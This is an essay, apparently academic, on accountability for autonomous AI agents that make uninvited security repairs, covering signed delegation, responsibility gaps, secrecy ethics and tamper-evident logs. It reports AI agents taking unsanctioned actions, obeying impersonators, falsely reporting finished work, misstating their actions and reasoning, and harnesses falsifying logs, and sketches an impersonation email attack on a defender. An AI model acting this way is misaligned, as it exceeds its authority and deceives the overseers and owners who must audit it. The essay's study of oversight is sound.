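Stolen keys are the most obvious way for the scheme to fail. A thief's agent would look like the operator's, and the hospital might trust it more than an agent with no signature. The operator can withdraw a stolen key, but only after noticing the theft, and a dishonest operator could invent a theft to escape blame. Short delegations help because a stolen one soon expires, but not if the thief has the operator's main key and can sign new delegations.

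Actions by self-hosted models are harder to trace. An operator who downloads a model and runs it at home controls all the software. No provider keeps a record or can require an identifier, so the operator can still sign, but only by choice. The Shamblog similarly points out that AI companies' own safeguards do nothing about open-source models on personal computers.

For uninvited repairs, the most serious weakness of signed delegation may be that operators can opt out. An operator who may have committed a crime by fixing a gateway has good reason not to sign anything. A website can refuse agents without credentials at its login page, but an agent that comes in through a flaw never reaches that page. Signed delegation spreads most easily where both sides want it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed mandates to show that a shopper authorised a purchase, and the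 merchant has every reason to check them because it wants to be paid.

A registry could reduce that fear by giving the hospital the operator's pseudonym and a working contact address, and releasing the operator's real name only to a court. The hospital could then ask about the repair and still seek compensation. The registry would probably attract some operators who now stay anonymous out of caution, but not those who expect to be sued.

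Standards work was still at an early stage in 2026. The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US standards agency NIST announced in February, lists agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities, according to Shapira and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group in 2025 to let automated programs sign their requests to websites. Signed requests would help a website recognise a company's agent, but recognising the company is only one of the four links.

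### When no person chose the act

A complete chain may still end in an operator's instruction to stop attacks, with no mention of the hospital. The agent picked the gateway. Philosophers have argued about such cases for two decades. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called the problem the responsibility gap. He argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be fairly held responsible for everything it does. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a war crime that neither could have foreseen, and pointless to punish the machine.

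Agents of Chaos shows that somebody other than the operator may have chosen an agent's act. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, chat access and the ability to run commands. Among the eleven cases Shapira and colleagues describe, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and could be fooled by impersonators. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what happened.

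The same could happen to an autonomous defender. An intruder might email it, posing as the hospital's head of IT, and ask it to "repair" the gateway by closing the port the security team uses. The intruder chose the act, but the operator supplied the agent and its abilities and let it take orders from an unverified email. Both bear some responsibility, though investigators are likely to find only the operator.

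Even when no intruder is involved, the operator also decides what an agent is allowed to access, whether anyone watches it and when to switch it off. Someone left the agent running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh, even if nobody chose the attack. AISI accepts this kind of responsibility in its report. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

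Matthias's argument also gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 per cent, included at least one unsanctioned action. AISI cautions that it cannot say how often this would happen elsewhere. But an operator who now gave the same model a similar task and the same access could hardly call an unsanctioned action unforeseeable, even without knowing which outsider it would affect.

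An operator might test an agent carefully, limit its access, watch it closely and still be surprised by what it does. Blaming that operator would be unfair, so some responsibility gap remains. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is several gaps, and that having no one to blame is different from having no one to give an account. A blameless operator can still explain what the agent did, restore the port and pay for the lost day. The hospital mostly needs those things, and to get them from the operator it has to trace the operator but doesn't have to settle who, if anyone, deserves blame.

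### What an unmarked helper costs defenders

Tracing is slow and disruptive even in good conditions. AISI knew whose agents it was dealing with and had full transcripts, but it still had to halt its related tests, cut off internal access to its most capable models, isolate machines and spend days reading the transcripts. A hospital investigating an unexplained repair would not have such records.

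Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers' agents to blend in with legitimate ones and to strike many organisations at once, which would strain the security teams that decide which alerts to investigate. Unmarked defensive agents would add alerts to the same queue. For example, a team that has 160 hours a month for unexplained entries and needs 16 hours for each can investigate ten. If four of the ten turn out to be friendly repairs, the team will have spent 64 hours on them while other alerts waited. If each repair had a valid signature and a contact who answered the telephone, checking it might take two hours, which would free 56 hours in total, enough for three more investigations.

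The team can't save that time by ignoring entries that look helpful, like NOTROBIN's, because attackers would soon learn to imitate any behaviour that defenders had stopped checking.

Defensive agents that do not identify themselves could also distort research on attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend agent honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract attackers' agents so that defenders can study those agents. A defensive agent searching for vulnerable machines would find the decoys too, and researchers who could not identify it might well record its visit as an attack.

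## Whether success makes up for missing accountability

Suppose the hospital's repair kept the intruders out and broke nothing else, and nobody ever encrypted the patient records. It may then seem petty to complain that the operator left no name, and a patient whose surgery went ahead that morning probably wouldn't complain.

There are four main arguments that the good result doesn't make up for the missing accountability. They concern what anyone can know about silent repairs, the operator's power over the hospital, whether the operator's policy could survive being made public, and what the hospital fails to learn. All four face serious objections, and there is also a decent case for helping anonymously.

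### Counting the failures

Anyone who claims that unattributed repairs usually work has to count the failures, but these are hard to recognize as failed repairs. If an agent closes a port and the laboratory's results stop reaching the wards, hospital staff will suspect a broken switch or an attack and log the outage as one or the other. The failure never enters the record of repairs, so the record overstates how often repairs work.

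Suppose an agent makes 1,000 repairs, and 20 of them break something the owner needs. Of those 20 owners, 15 blame a fault, four blame an attacker, and one works out that a stranger's fix was responsible. Of the 980 successful repairs, one in ten becomes known, because the operator boasts about it or a researcher recognises the work. The public record then contains 98 successes and one failure, so the failure rate appears to be about 1 per cent when it is actually 2 per cent.

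In general, if f is the true failure rate, a the share of failures that people recognise as repairs, and b the share of successes that they recognise, then

visible failure rate = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

The operator may record an even higher success rate, because an agent that checks only that the flaw is closed before disconnecting will log all 1,000 repairs as successes.

A run of American outages in November 2026 shows how hard it is to establish a cause from outside, though there is no evidence that an uninvited repair played any part in them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 11 November. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase reported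 a software bug on the 16th, and Apple blamed an internal update on the 17th. The government said there was "zero" indication of a link between the outages or of an attack. Goldstein (2026) writes in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that the absence of attackers is the scary part.

Microsoft traced part of its trouble to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. A repair can look fine for months before it fails, and an agent that leaves the hospital's gateway after eight minutes won't find out if its repair fails later.

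The National Security Agency also lost an internal network on 17 November, "during scheduled routine maintenance", by its own account. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that the agency had been patching security flaws and that some systems had not come back up. Both accounts can be true, but the agency did not mention that a security fix was to blame. In the same month, news emerged of a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. A fault, a botched fix and a break-in can look alike to the public, which has to rely on the organisation's explanation, and after an unattributed repair the organisation may not have one.

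The bias could also run the other way. People investigate breakdowns and ignore things that work, so failures may be easier to spot than successes. That may be why Welchia, a worm that was meant to protect networks but clogged them, is so well known. If people recognised one failure in ten but only one success in a hundred, the same 2 per cent failure rate would look like 17 per cent.

This objection is right about the bias, but it doesn't help someone who wants to excuse the missing name by pointing to good results. If the visible rate could be 1 per cent or 17 per cent, nobody has established that the results are good. We also can't safely assume that failures are rare. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is still worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

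However, this argument is about records. An anonymous operator could answer most of this objection to its silence by publishing a log of its repairs and giving owners a way to report breakages.

### A power that nobody checks

Even an operator with a perfect and published record would have a power that the hospital cannot control. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) starts from the old Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still a slave, because even if the master lets the slave do anything, the slave acts only with the master's permission. Pettit calls this domination. A person suffers it when another agent can interfere in their choices more or less at will, for example by removing or misrepresenting an option, even if the person never notices the power and the agent never uses it.

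Applied to the hospital, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere in their choices at will, however kindly that person behaves.
2. An operator who can enter the hospital's gateway, and whom nobody can identify, can interfere at will in how the hospital runs its network.
3. A successful repair is a kind use of that power and does not take the power away.
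4. So a successful repair does not answer the hospital's complaint.

Under the first premise, not all interference is wrong. Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. The friend restricts the man's choices, but on terms the man set. The hospital's paid security company likewise acts on the hospital's terms, whereas the unknown operator set its own.

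Anonymity matters because Pettit does not accept goodwill as a sufficient check on power. In his view, people need protection that doesn't depend on the powerful party's will, usually a law that gives them some recourse. The hospital could sue an operator it can identify, which is an imperfect check, but if nobody can find the operator, only its conscience restrains it.

Pettit's account does not fit this case perfectly. He accepts that domination matters only for its effect on individual people, so the complaint belongs to the hospital's staff and patients, and the basic freedoms he wants to protect matter more than a gateway's settings. He also holds that agents can dominate others only if they know about their power, so an operator that has never heard of the hospital may not qualify. Its software might, because Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal in changing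 conditions, guided by its picture of its surroundings. If the program picks the gateway while its operator is asleep, it is fair to say that the program dominates the hospital, odd as that sounds.

Simpson thinks nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Citizens need the state to protect them from one another, and they need the power to resist the state together. But people who can jointly resist a state can also jointly attack any individual. Simpson imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave. All three are kind and none plans to harm him. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree, because he does as he likes only as long as they stay kind. Since everybody lives among people who could gang up on them, Simpson concludes that everybody is dominated. On this reasoning, a hospital connected to the internet is already at the mercy of thousands of strangers who could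 attack it, and one more, if friendly, hardly changes its position.

Pettit replies that an agent that already has the power to interfere dominates others, but a collection of people who might one day form such an agent does not. This may not satisfy Simpson, since the masters in Simpson's example could agree on an attack in minutes, but it works reasonably well for the hospital. An operator whose agent is already scanning for gateways has power over the gateway tonight, while a stranger who might buy a capable agent next year does not.

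I think the strongest objection to the argument concerns its third premise. Closing the flaw also locks out the operator, unless it kept a back door or can find another way in.

A clean repair can therefore leave the operator with less power over the hospital than before. The argument is much stronger against an operator that can get back into the gateway whenever it likes by exploiting whatever flaw comes next.

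In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit has picked the wrong complaint. As Pettit describes it, Kolodny thinks people object mainly to inferiority, or standing below someone else in a hierarchy. Inferiority requires a real relationship between individuals who are aware of the difference in power, and it matters less if the difference is brief or easy to escape. The hospital has no relationship with the operator, doesn't know about it, and was in its power for only a few minutes. On this view the hospital has little to complain about. The operator's anonymity may even be better for the hospital, because a famous technology company that rescued hospitals under its own name could come to expect gratitude and deference from them.

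This is a good point about named rescuers, but it implies that an operator could reduce the hospital's grievance simply by hiding better. Pettit's account makes more sense of the anger of an administrator who discovers a year later that a stranger had been able to change the network all along.

Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025) defends a position between the two, that the ability to interfere at will amounts to domination only if it rests on a lasting inequality of power. On this view, a company's ability to enter most of a country's hospital networks would probably count as domination, but a hobbyist's ability to fix one gateway probably would not.

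### Whether the policy could survive publicity

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a test that can be applied to an operator's claim that it has no wish to dominate anyone and follows a sensible policy. He held that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim is incompatible with publicity", a maxim being the general policy behind an action. Under this test, a policy of changing strangers' machines without telling them is unjust because it would collapse if people knew about it, since owners would look for the changes or block them.

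The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains the limits of the test. Kant meant it for politics, so applying it to a private operator is an extension, though a natural one when the operator decides for thousands of strangers. He had in mind an ideal, rational public, so the test does not require anyone to publish anything. The test can show that a policy is unjust but not that it is just, because a policy that passes may still be unjust for other reasons.

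The main difficulty with Kant's publicity test is that the result depends on how the policy is worded. A police raid on the local mafia would fail if the police announced the date, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. Likewise, "delete the foothold on this gateway at 03:12" would fail the test, while "protect hospitals from criminals" would easily pass. Kant did not say which wording to test, so an operator can pick a flattering one.

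The legal philosopher David Luban, whose 1996 essay the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that a policy's failure when made public is a sign of injustice only if whatever makes it fail has some moral justification. If the intruder would respond to publicity by switching to a second way in, that doesn't count against the repair. If the hospital would refuse the repair because a supplier needs the port until Friday, the policy would fail for a good reason. Luban's suggestion therefore permits hiding the repair from the intruder but counts heavily against hiding it from the hospital.

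Luban also points out that officials who expect publicity are more likely to make policies that could withstand it. An operator that will never have to explain itself can easily assume that the public would agree with it.

Kant's second, positive principle, which *affirmative principle of publicity* (2009) quotes, is that policies needing publicity to succeed are in harmony with both right and politics. Telling hospitals to change stolen passwords is such a policy, since it works only if the hospitals hear about it.

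### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, thought nearly the opposite of Kant. He was a utilitarian, so he judged acts by how much good they do overall, and he argued that some acts can do good only if they stay secret. Such acts are harmless or useful while they are rare, but publicity would make them common. An occasional lie may do more good than harm, for example, but if everyone accepted such lies, people would soon lie whenever it suited them. Sidgwick thought this opinion about secrecy should itself stay fairly secret.

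A silent repairer has a serious argument for secrecy. Suppose a very skilled operator can fix hospital gateways with almost no failures. The repairs do good only while they stay secret, because if the operator announced them, hundreds of less skilled people would copy it and some would knock out hospitals.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, quotes their discussion of a surgeon who could kill one patient during a delicate operation and use the organs to save four others. They conclude that killing the patient would be right, but only if the surgeon could expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend it to others. Many readers will take this conclusion as a reason to reject the theory.

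Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the colonial officials who made simple rules for the people they governed and exempted themselves. In an interview reprinted in Caplan's *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer replies that the colonial arrogance is objectionable but not an essential part of the view. He has a point, since an operator can keep a secret from hospital administrators without thinking they are fools. But it must still believe it is entitled to decide for them. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, notes that adults control what young children see and hear for the children's own good, and justify this by the children's immaturity. An operator can't justify keeping secrets from a hospital's IT department that way, because the staff are adults.

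Brad Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, defends the requirement that De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject, which is that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance. One of his reasons is that people use moral rules to justify their behaviour to one another. An operator that follows a secret rule cannot offer the hospital that kind of justification.

Even for those who accept Sidgwick's theory, his argument fails here because it supports much less secrecy than the operator wants. The risk of imitation is at most a reason not to publicize the intervention, and a confidential telephone call to the hospital would not inspire hundreds of imitators.

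The operator would also have to judge the odds well. Let B be the good that a secret repair does, C the harm that would follow if the practice became known, and p the chance that it becomes known. The repair does more good than harm on average only if pC is less than B. If C is 50 times B, p has to be below 2 per cent. An operator might be able to estimate B, but it can only guess at C and p, and it has reason to guess low. It also has to be right about its own skill, and if 200 operators each believe they are among the ten best, at least 190 of them are wrong.

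Singer's example of useful secrecy is far milder than the surgeon. He suggests that recommending gifts of 10 per cent of income may raise more money for the poor than asking for everything people can spare, but he adds that he would explain his reasoning to anyone who asked why the figure wasn't higher. The hospital doesn't know whom to ask for an explanation.

### What the owner doesn't learn

An intruder usually gets in because of a problem beyond the particular flaw. Perhaps the hospital's gateway was missing from the list of machines that staff update, or the person who read the manufacturer's warnings had left. A break-in normally leads to an investigation that finds this problem. If an agent repairs the flaw without telling anyone, nobody investigates and the problem remains, so the next flaw will stay open just as long.

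Repeated repairs could make this worse. Suppose criminals would break into the hospital four times a year, but an agent stops three of the attempts without telling anyone. The managers see one incident, conclude that their defences are fairly good, and set the security budget accordingly. If the agent's operator then loses interest or goes to prison, the hospital faces four break-ins a year with a budget meant for one.

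The hospital's managers rely on the helper without knowing it exists, because they have misread their own record. A sceptic could object that people take more risks when they know someone will rescue them, and the managers don't know. That objection applies only to deliberate reliance. The managers rely on the helper by mistake, so unlike people who knowingly depend on a rescuer, they have no reason to prepare for the day the help stops.

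The better objection is that owners often learn nothing from a warning either. In the notification experiments, most of the people who received an email about a flaw left it unfixed. Not telling the owner of an old home router about a repair may therefore do very little harm. The objection is weaker for a hospital, which has staff to investigate and a legal duty to protect its records. Other people, including the gateway's manufacturer, can also learn from the report. But there seems to be no study of how silent repairs affect what owners do later, so we can only guess at the size of the effect.

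### The case for staying anonymous

None of this means that a helper has to publish its name, and the most obvious reason not to is retaliation. Criminals who lose a profitable foothold may attack whoever removed it, and an individual volunteer has far less protection than the FBI. A helper may also fear a lawsuit or prosecution, but the possibility of facing a claim for damage is a large part of what accountability means, even though some of these cases would be unfair, as Daniel Cuthbert's conviction arguably was.

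The debate over the secret ballot involved a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeremy Bentham thought secrecy suitable for elections because publicity would expose voters to pressure from interests opposed to the public's. John Stuart Mill replied that voting is a duty to others, so people should vote where the public can see and criticize their choices, except where powerful people could bully them. Bentham's reasoning would allow a repairer to hide from a criminal gang. But Mill's reasoning also applies to the repairer, and more strongly than to a voter, because a single repair can stop a laboratory, while a vote rarely changes anything.

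Secrecy can also deny attackers useful information, since they can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers now use language models to take security patches apart, find the flaws they fix and attack machines that haven't been patched. But Schneier (2004) argues in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrecy usually gives only a false sense of security. He was writing about an American government request to keep reports of network outages secret, in case terrorists used them as a "virtual road map". Both views can be right, because the value of keeping a flaw secret depends on how long attackers would take to find it anyway. That time has probably shortened a lot since 2004, which weakens the case for long secrecy and makes the first few days more important.

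An emergency may also leave no time for introductions, but that excuses a delay of minutes, not of days.

Anonymous giving is a more attractive comparison, but an imperfect one. The medieval philosopher Maimonides ranked charity in which giver and recipient do not know each other above almost every other kind, because it spares the recipient embarrassment. An operator that makes an anonymous repair also seeks no thanks. But a donor gives away their own money, and the recipient can see the gift and usually refuse it. An operator that changes the hospital's gateway is more like a stranger who enters a house at night to mend the boiler, and most householders would want to know how he got in.

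Whistleblowers are a closer comparison still, since they often break rules to prevent harm and have good reason to fear retaliation. Anonymous whistleblowing is acceptable because somebody else can check the claim before acting on it. If an anonymous caller tells the hospital about a foothold in its gateway, staff can look for it, and it hardly matters who called. An anonymous repair skips that check. Whistleblowing law also tends to offer confidentiality, which is different from anonymity. Under the European Union's 2019 directive, for instance, the staff who receive a report may well know the whistleblower's name, but they generally have to keep it from everyone else.

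A registry that released names only to a court could give the repairer confidentiality, which would meet most of its legitimate needs. An operator that refused even this would have to explain why the registry and the courts should not know its identity.

More general defences of secrecy support the same conclusion. Kogelmann's *Secret Government* argues that the drawbacks of transparency are as weighty as the arguments for it. Bruno's *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017) defends concealment in some settings, including dissent, but also calls for adversarial checks on unjustifiable secrecy.

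### Secret acts under public rules

Some policies work only in secret, but secrecy keeps citizens from judging them. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes allowing secret acts under rules that the public has openly discussed and accepted. For example, drivers don't know which cars are unmarked police cars, but they know that such cars exist and can elect people who will ban them.

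The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which an agency refuses to say whether a document exists. It finds this compatible with Kant's test as long as there are procedural checks and the public can debate the permitted reasons for refusing. Sidgwick's doctrine goes much further, because he wanted to conceal that anyone was keeping such secrets.

Thompson's answer works well for the FBI's botnet warrants, because the rule behind them is public and the computers' owners find out later. It works less well for the American programme of August 2026. Some of that programme's rules are classified, so citizens cannot fully discuss them, let alone the operations. The people most affected are also likely to be foreigners, like the dentist in Lyon, who never had a say in the rules.

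A private operator is in a weaker position than either. Even if it published its rules, nobody else would have agreed to them. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, which revisits Thompson's defence, examines whether a democratic state's authority can extend to secret uses of power, but a private operator has no such authority either way.

Hospitals could agree to these repairs in advance. An association of hospitals might vote to let approved defenders enter members' gateways in an emergency, provided they tell the affected hospital's security team within a day. Members that objected could opt out. The association would know the defenders' names but could keep them from the public, and the repairs would have members' consent while staying secret from attackers. The association would also need someone to check that each repair followed the rules, because public rules don't restrain defenders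 if all evidence of violations stays secret.

### One rescue, a standing policy and a dangerous disclosure

These arguments are stronger against some silent repairs than others. In the first case, an operator comes across the hospital's gateway by chance, stops an attack in progress and never does anything similar again. One repair is little evidence about failure rates, and the operator had power over the hospital only briefly. If the danger was real and nobody answered the telephone, success is strong evidence that entering was worthwhile. But it does not justify the operator's silence afterwards. The hospital still needs to find out how the intruders got in and what they took, and the operator could have told it without losing any of the benefit of the repair.

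Now suppose the operator runs the agent every night and has repaired 300 hospital gateways without telling anyone. The failure rate then matters a lot, and nobody can check it. The operator can enter hospital networks almost at will, and some managers are probably basing budgets on a false record. Sidgwick's defence also fails, because the practice is unlikely to stay secret. If each repair has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance of keeping it secret through 300 repairs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Even 300 perfect repairs would not justify this policy, because the operator could have asked somebody each time and never did.

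The hardest case is a rescue whose disclosure would endanger other hospitals. Suppose 40 others use the same gateway, and the manufacturer needs ten days to produce a patch. If the operator sends the first hospital a full description of the flaw, there is a 10 per cent chance that it leaks. A leak would give each of the 40 a 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in, or two break-ins on average. Sending the full description therefore leads to an average of 0.2 break-ins. If the operator says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the intruders return to the first hospital with stolen passwords, an average of 0.1. On these invented figures, silence is better than a full description.

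But the operator could take a third option and tell the hospital that intruders had access and that staff should change every password, without describing the flaw. If that reduces the chance of a leak to 1 per cent and keeps the intruders out, the expected number of break-ins falls to 0.02. The operator can give the details to the manufacturer, which needs them to write the patch. Once the patch is out, attackers can work out the flaw from it, so the operator no longer has a reason to withhold the details from anyone who runs the gateway.

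## What an autonomous defender should record and disclose

Nobody was watching the agent during its eight minutes on the gateway, so the operator can tell the hospital what happened only if the agent recorded its actions as it worked. The operator then has to show that record to people who can act on it.

### The record for the hospital repair

The table shows what a full record would have contained if the agent had telephoned before acting that night. For each field, it gives an example entry and the question the field would let an auditor answer.

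| Field | Example entry | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and operator | The agent's identifier and model version, its instructions as they stood at 03:12, and the operator's name or registered pseudonym | Who ran the agent, and what had they told it to do? |
| Authority relied on | No permission from the hospital; the operator relies on an emergency | Did anyone permit this change to this machine? |
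| Evidence of the threat | Where the foothold was, and when it last contacted the intruder's server | Was the danger real and urgent? |
| Alternatives considered | Called the hospital at 03:05 and 03:09 without reaching IT; rejected blocking the intruder's address because the intruder had used three | Would asking, waiting or a milder step have worked? |
| State before and after | Open ports, running programs, firewall rules and software version at 03:12 and 03:20 | Did the repair work, and did anything else change? |
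| Exact change | Every command with its time and output: one file deleted, port 8443 closed | Could the repair have caused a later fault? |
| How to undo it | The command that reopens the port, a warning that this also reopens the flaw, and the location of an encrypted copy of the deleted file | Could the hospital reverse each change, and at what risk? |
| Contact for objections | A number that somebody answers at night, and the body that hears unresolved complaints | Could the hospital question the operator, object and claim compensation? |

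The authority field is the most awkward to fill in. An honest entry for this repair would state that nobody with rights over the gateway had agreed to it, which is close to admitting wrongdoing. Operators will be tempted to write something like "acting in the public interest" instead, which no auditor can check.

The snapshot from before the repair is easy to neglect, but it may settle a dispute about the repair. If the laboratory's results stop arriving at 6 a.m., the two snapshots show whether port 8443 was open when the agent arrived. The first also shows what the agent could have known, because it would contain any administrator's note about leaving the port open until Friday.

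The hospital needs separate instructions for undoing each change, because it may want to restore the port without restoring the intruder's foothold. Some network equipment can reverse a new setting automatically unless an administrator confirms it within a few minutes, which stops engineers from locking themselves out. On a gateway under attack, the same feature would let the intruder back in at a predictable time, so a person at the hospital should decide whether to reverse a change.

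An auditor also needs to know who wrote each field. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes this point about agent records generally. The agent wrote the entry about telephoning the hospital, so the telephone company's own record of the calls is much better evidence.

### A log that shows later changes

An operator that dislikes what the record shows could edit it before anyone asks. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by chaining the entries together:

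h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the i-th entry, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a value of fixed length. Each hash depends on the current entry and the previous hash, and therefore on every entry the agent has written so far.

A toy version can be worked by hand. Let H(a, e) be the last three digits of 37a + 11e, and start the chain from h(0) = 1. The agent makes three entries, which are 12 for the number of settings it copied, 212 for the number of files it opened and 8443 for the port it closed.

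37 × 1 + 11 × 12 = 169, so h(1) = 169

37 × 169 + 11 × 212 = 8,585, so h(2) = 585

37 × 585 + 11 × 8,443 = 114,518, so h(3) = 518

Suppose some of the 212 files were patient records, and the operator later changes the number to 12. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 385, but the log still shows 585. If the operator replaces 585 with 385, the third hash comes out as 118 instead of 518. The operator can replace that too, which leaves a false log whose hashes all match.

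Somebody else must therefore hold a copy of the latest hash. If the agent had sent 518 to the hospital at 03:20, the hospital would see that a log whose last hash was 118 was not the original. The hospital cannot learn the log's contents from the number, so the operator can send it and still keep the log secret.

The toy function is too weak for real use. It gives the same result for 1,212 files as for 212, so a dishonest operator could replace one number with the other unnoticed. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one.

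The interval at which the agent sends out its latest hash determines how much recent history someone could lose or replace unnoticed, as *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots, points out. If the agent sent a hash only on the hour, the operator could rewrite the whole hospital repair at any time before 04:00. The agent should send a hash at least after each repair, and preferably after each command.

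*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who chained hashes to timestamp documents, and to later designs that arrange the hashes in a tree. With a tree, an operator can prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by supplying about 20 hashes. A hospital could therefore check the record of its own repair without seeing anyone else's.

### Secret now, open to audit later

Hashes also let an operator keep a record secret temporarily and still be audited later. The operator publishes the record's hash on the night of the repair and the record itself once disclosure is safe. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the record hasn't changed since that night. The record should contain a long random number. Otherwise, an outsider could try every hospital's name with every common port until one combination produced the published hash.

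Anthropic (2026) uses this method for the software flaws that its models find. Its public ledger contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. Outsiders see only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainer. The ledger then shows the flaw's severity, and it adds the software's name when the disclosure period ends. A withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date.

If withdrawn entries could be hidden, an operator could publish the hashes of five different accounts of the same repair and later reveal whichever one looked best. If every hash stays permanently visible, the operator would have to explain the other four.

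However, the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day anyone calculated the hash. An operator that wants to prove when it wrote something needs an outsider, such as a timestamping service, to sign the hash that day. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about whole logs, which still require trust in the operator if they never leave its control.

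Publishing a hash also doesn't oblige anyone to publish the record behind it. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings in the ledger had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still secret. Anthropic has since published many more details, but only its own policy and public embarrassment obliged it to. An operator with less reputation to lose would need an enforceable deadline.

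### What a sound chain can miss

A chained log protects only what the agent wrote down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a system, lists completeness as a non-goal.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hash chain can verify even when the log is false. The researchers altered a coding tool's harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had hashed the false entries like any others. Omissions also happen by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, another popular harness, which the researchers had not altered, left out actions the model had requested.

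Zhao proves that a better chain would not help an auditor confirm that the agent did only what it logged. Suppose the agent only repairs the gateway on Monday, then on Tuesday makes an identical repair but also looks through the payroll system without logging it. The entries for the two days are the same, so an auditor who has only the log must reach the same verdict on both and can't confirm that the agent kept to the gateway on either. One authenticated breach is enough to contradict the operator's claim that the agent kept to the gateway, but confirming that claim takes independent evidence that would have revealed any breach. An auditor who has neither should call the claim undecidable and name the missing record.

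The best safeguard against altered records is a separate log kept by someone else. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between harness and model outside the harness's control. They compared this log with the harness's own and caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used coding tasks in a sandbox, and nobody was trying to evade the second log.

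The model provider, the hosting company and the hospital's gateway could each supply part of a second account of the hospital repair. The gateway's log is closest to the events, but the agent can reach it, so the hospital should send a copy elsewhere as the gateway writes it. A model running on the operator's own computer has no provider to keep a record. An operator determined to hide something could also run another agent from a server that none of these parties sees.

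Current software is unlikely to provide a second account by default. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### The reasons an agent gives

The "alternatives considered" field depends heavily on the agent's own account, and agents sometimes misreport their actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that agents misstated what they had done in 679 cases (10.3 per cent). Because the sample consists of complaints, it doesn't show how common this is in ordinary use.

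*The Agent Knew* (2026) looked at what four openly available models reported after breaking a rule. The models broke it in 2 to 13 per cent of episodes, after reading the fact that should have stopped them. For the two models that broke it least often, 46 and 71 per cent of the reports that followed were false, compared with 5 and 7 per cent for the other two. So an operator can't assume that an agent that rarely misbehaves in testing will report honestly when it does.

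An agent's reasoning can also mislead without containing a false statement. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. An autonomous defender might likewise write two paragraphs about protecting patients even though a phrase in its instructions triggered the repair.

An auditor can test a stated reason by rerunning the case with one fact changed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this kind to evaluate explanations of models' behaviour. If the agent still enters a copy of the gateway after the auditor has removed the foothold, the foothold probably wasn't the reason. The test needs several runs, because the agent may not choose the same action every time. It also needs the same model version and the original inputs, which is a good reason to record what the agent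 saw as well as what it wrote about it.

### A proposal for authorised defenders

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes rules and records for autonomous defenders working inside an organisation's own security team. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where the term means the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. An organisation would declare in advance which machines its agent may change, when it may change them, how sensitive their data may be, and which actions it may take. For example, it might let the agent isolate a laptop but forbid it to cancel every employee's login.

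The proposal has four engineering requirements:

- **Logging:** the agent must send its evidence to a store it cannot rewrite, and for high-impact uses the connection should carry data in one direction only.
- **Human intervention:** a qualified person must be able to understand an action and override it within a set time, and the most serious actions affecting logins or customers need two approvals.
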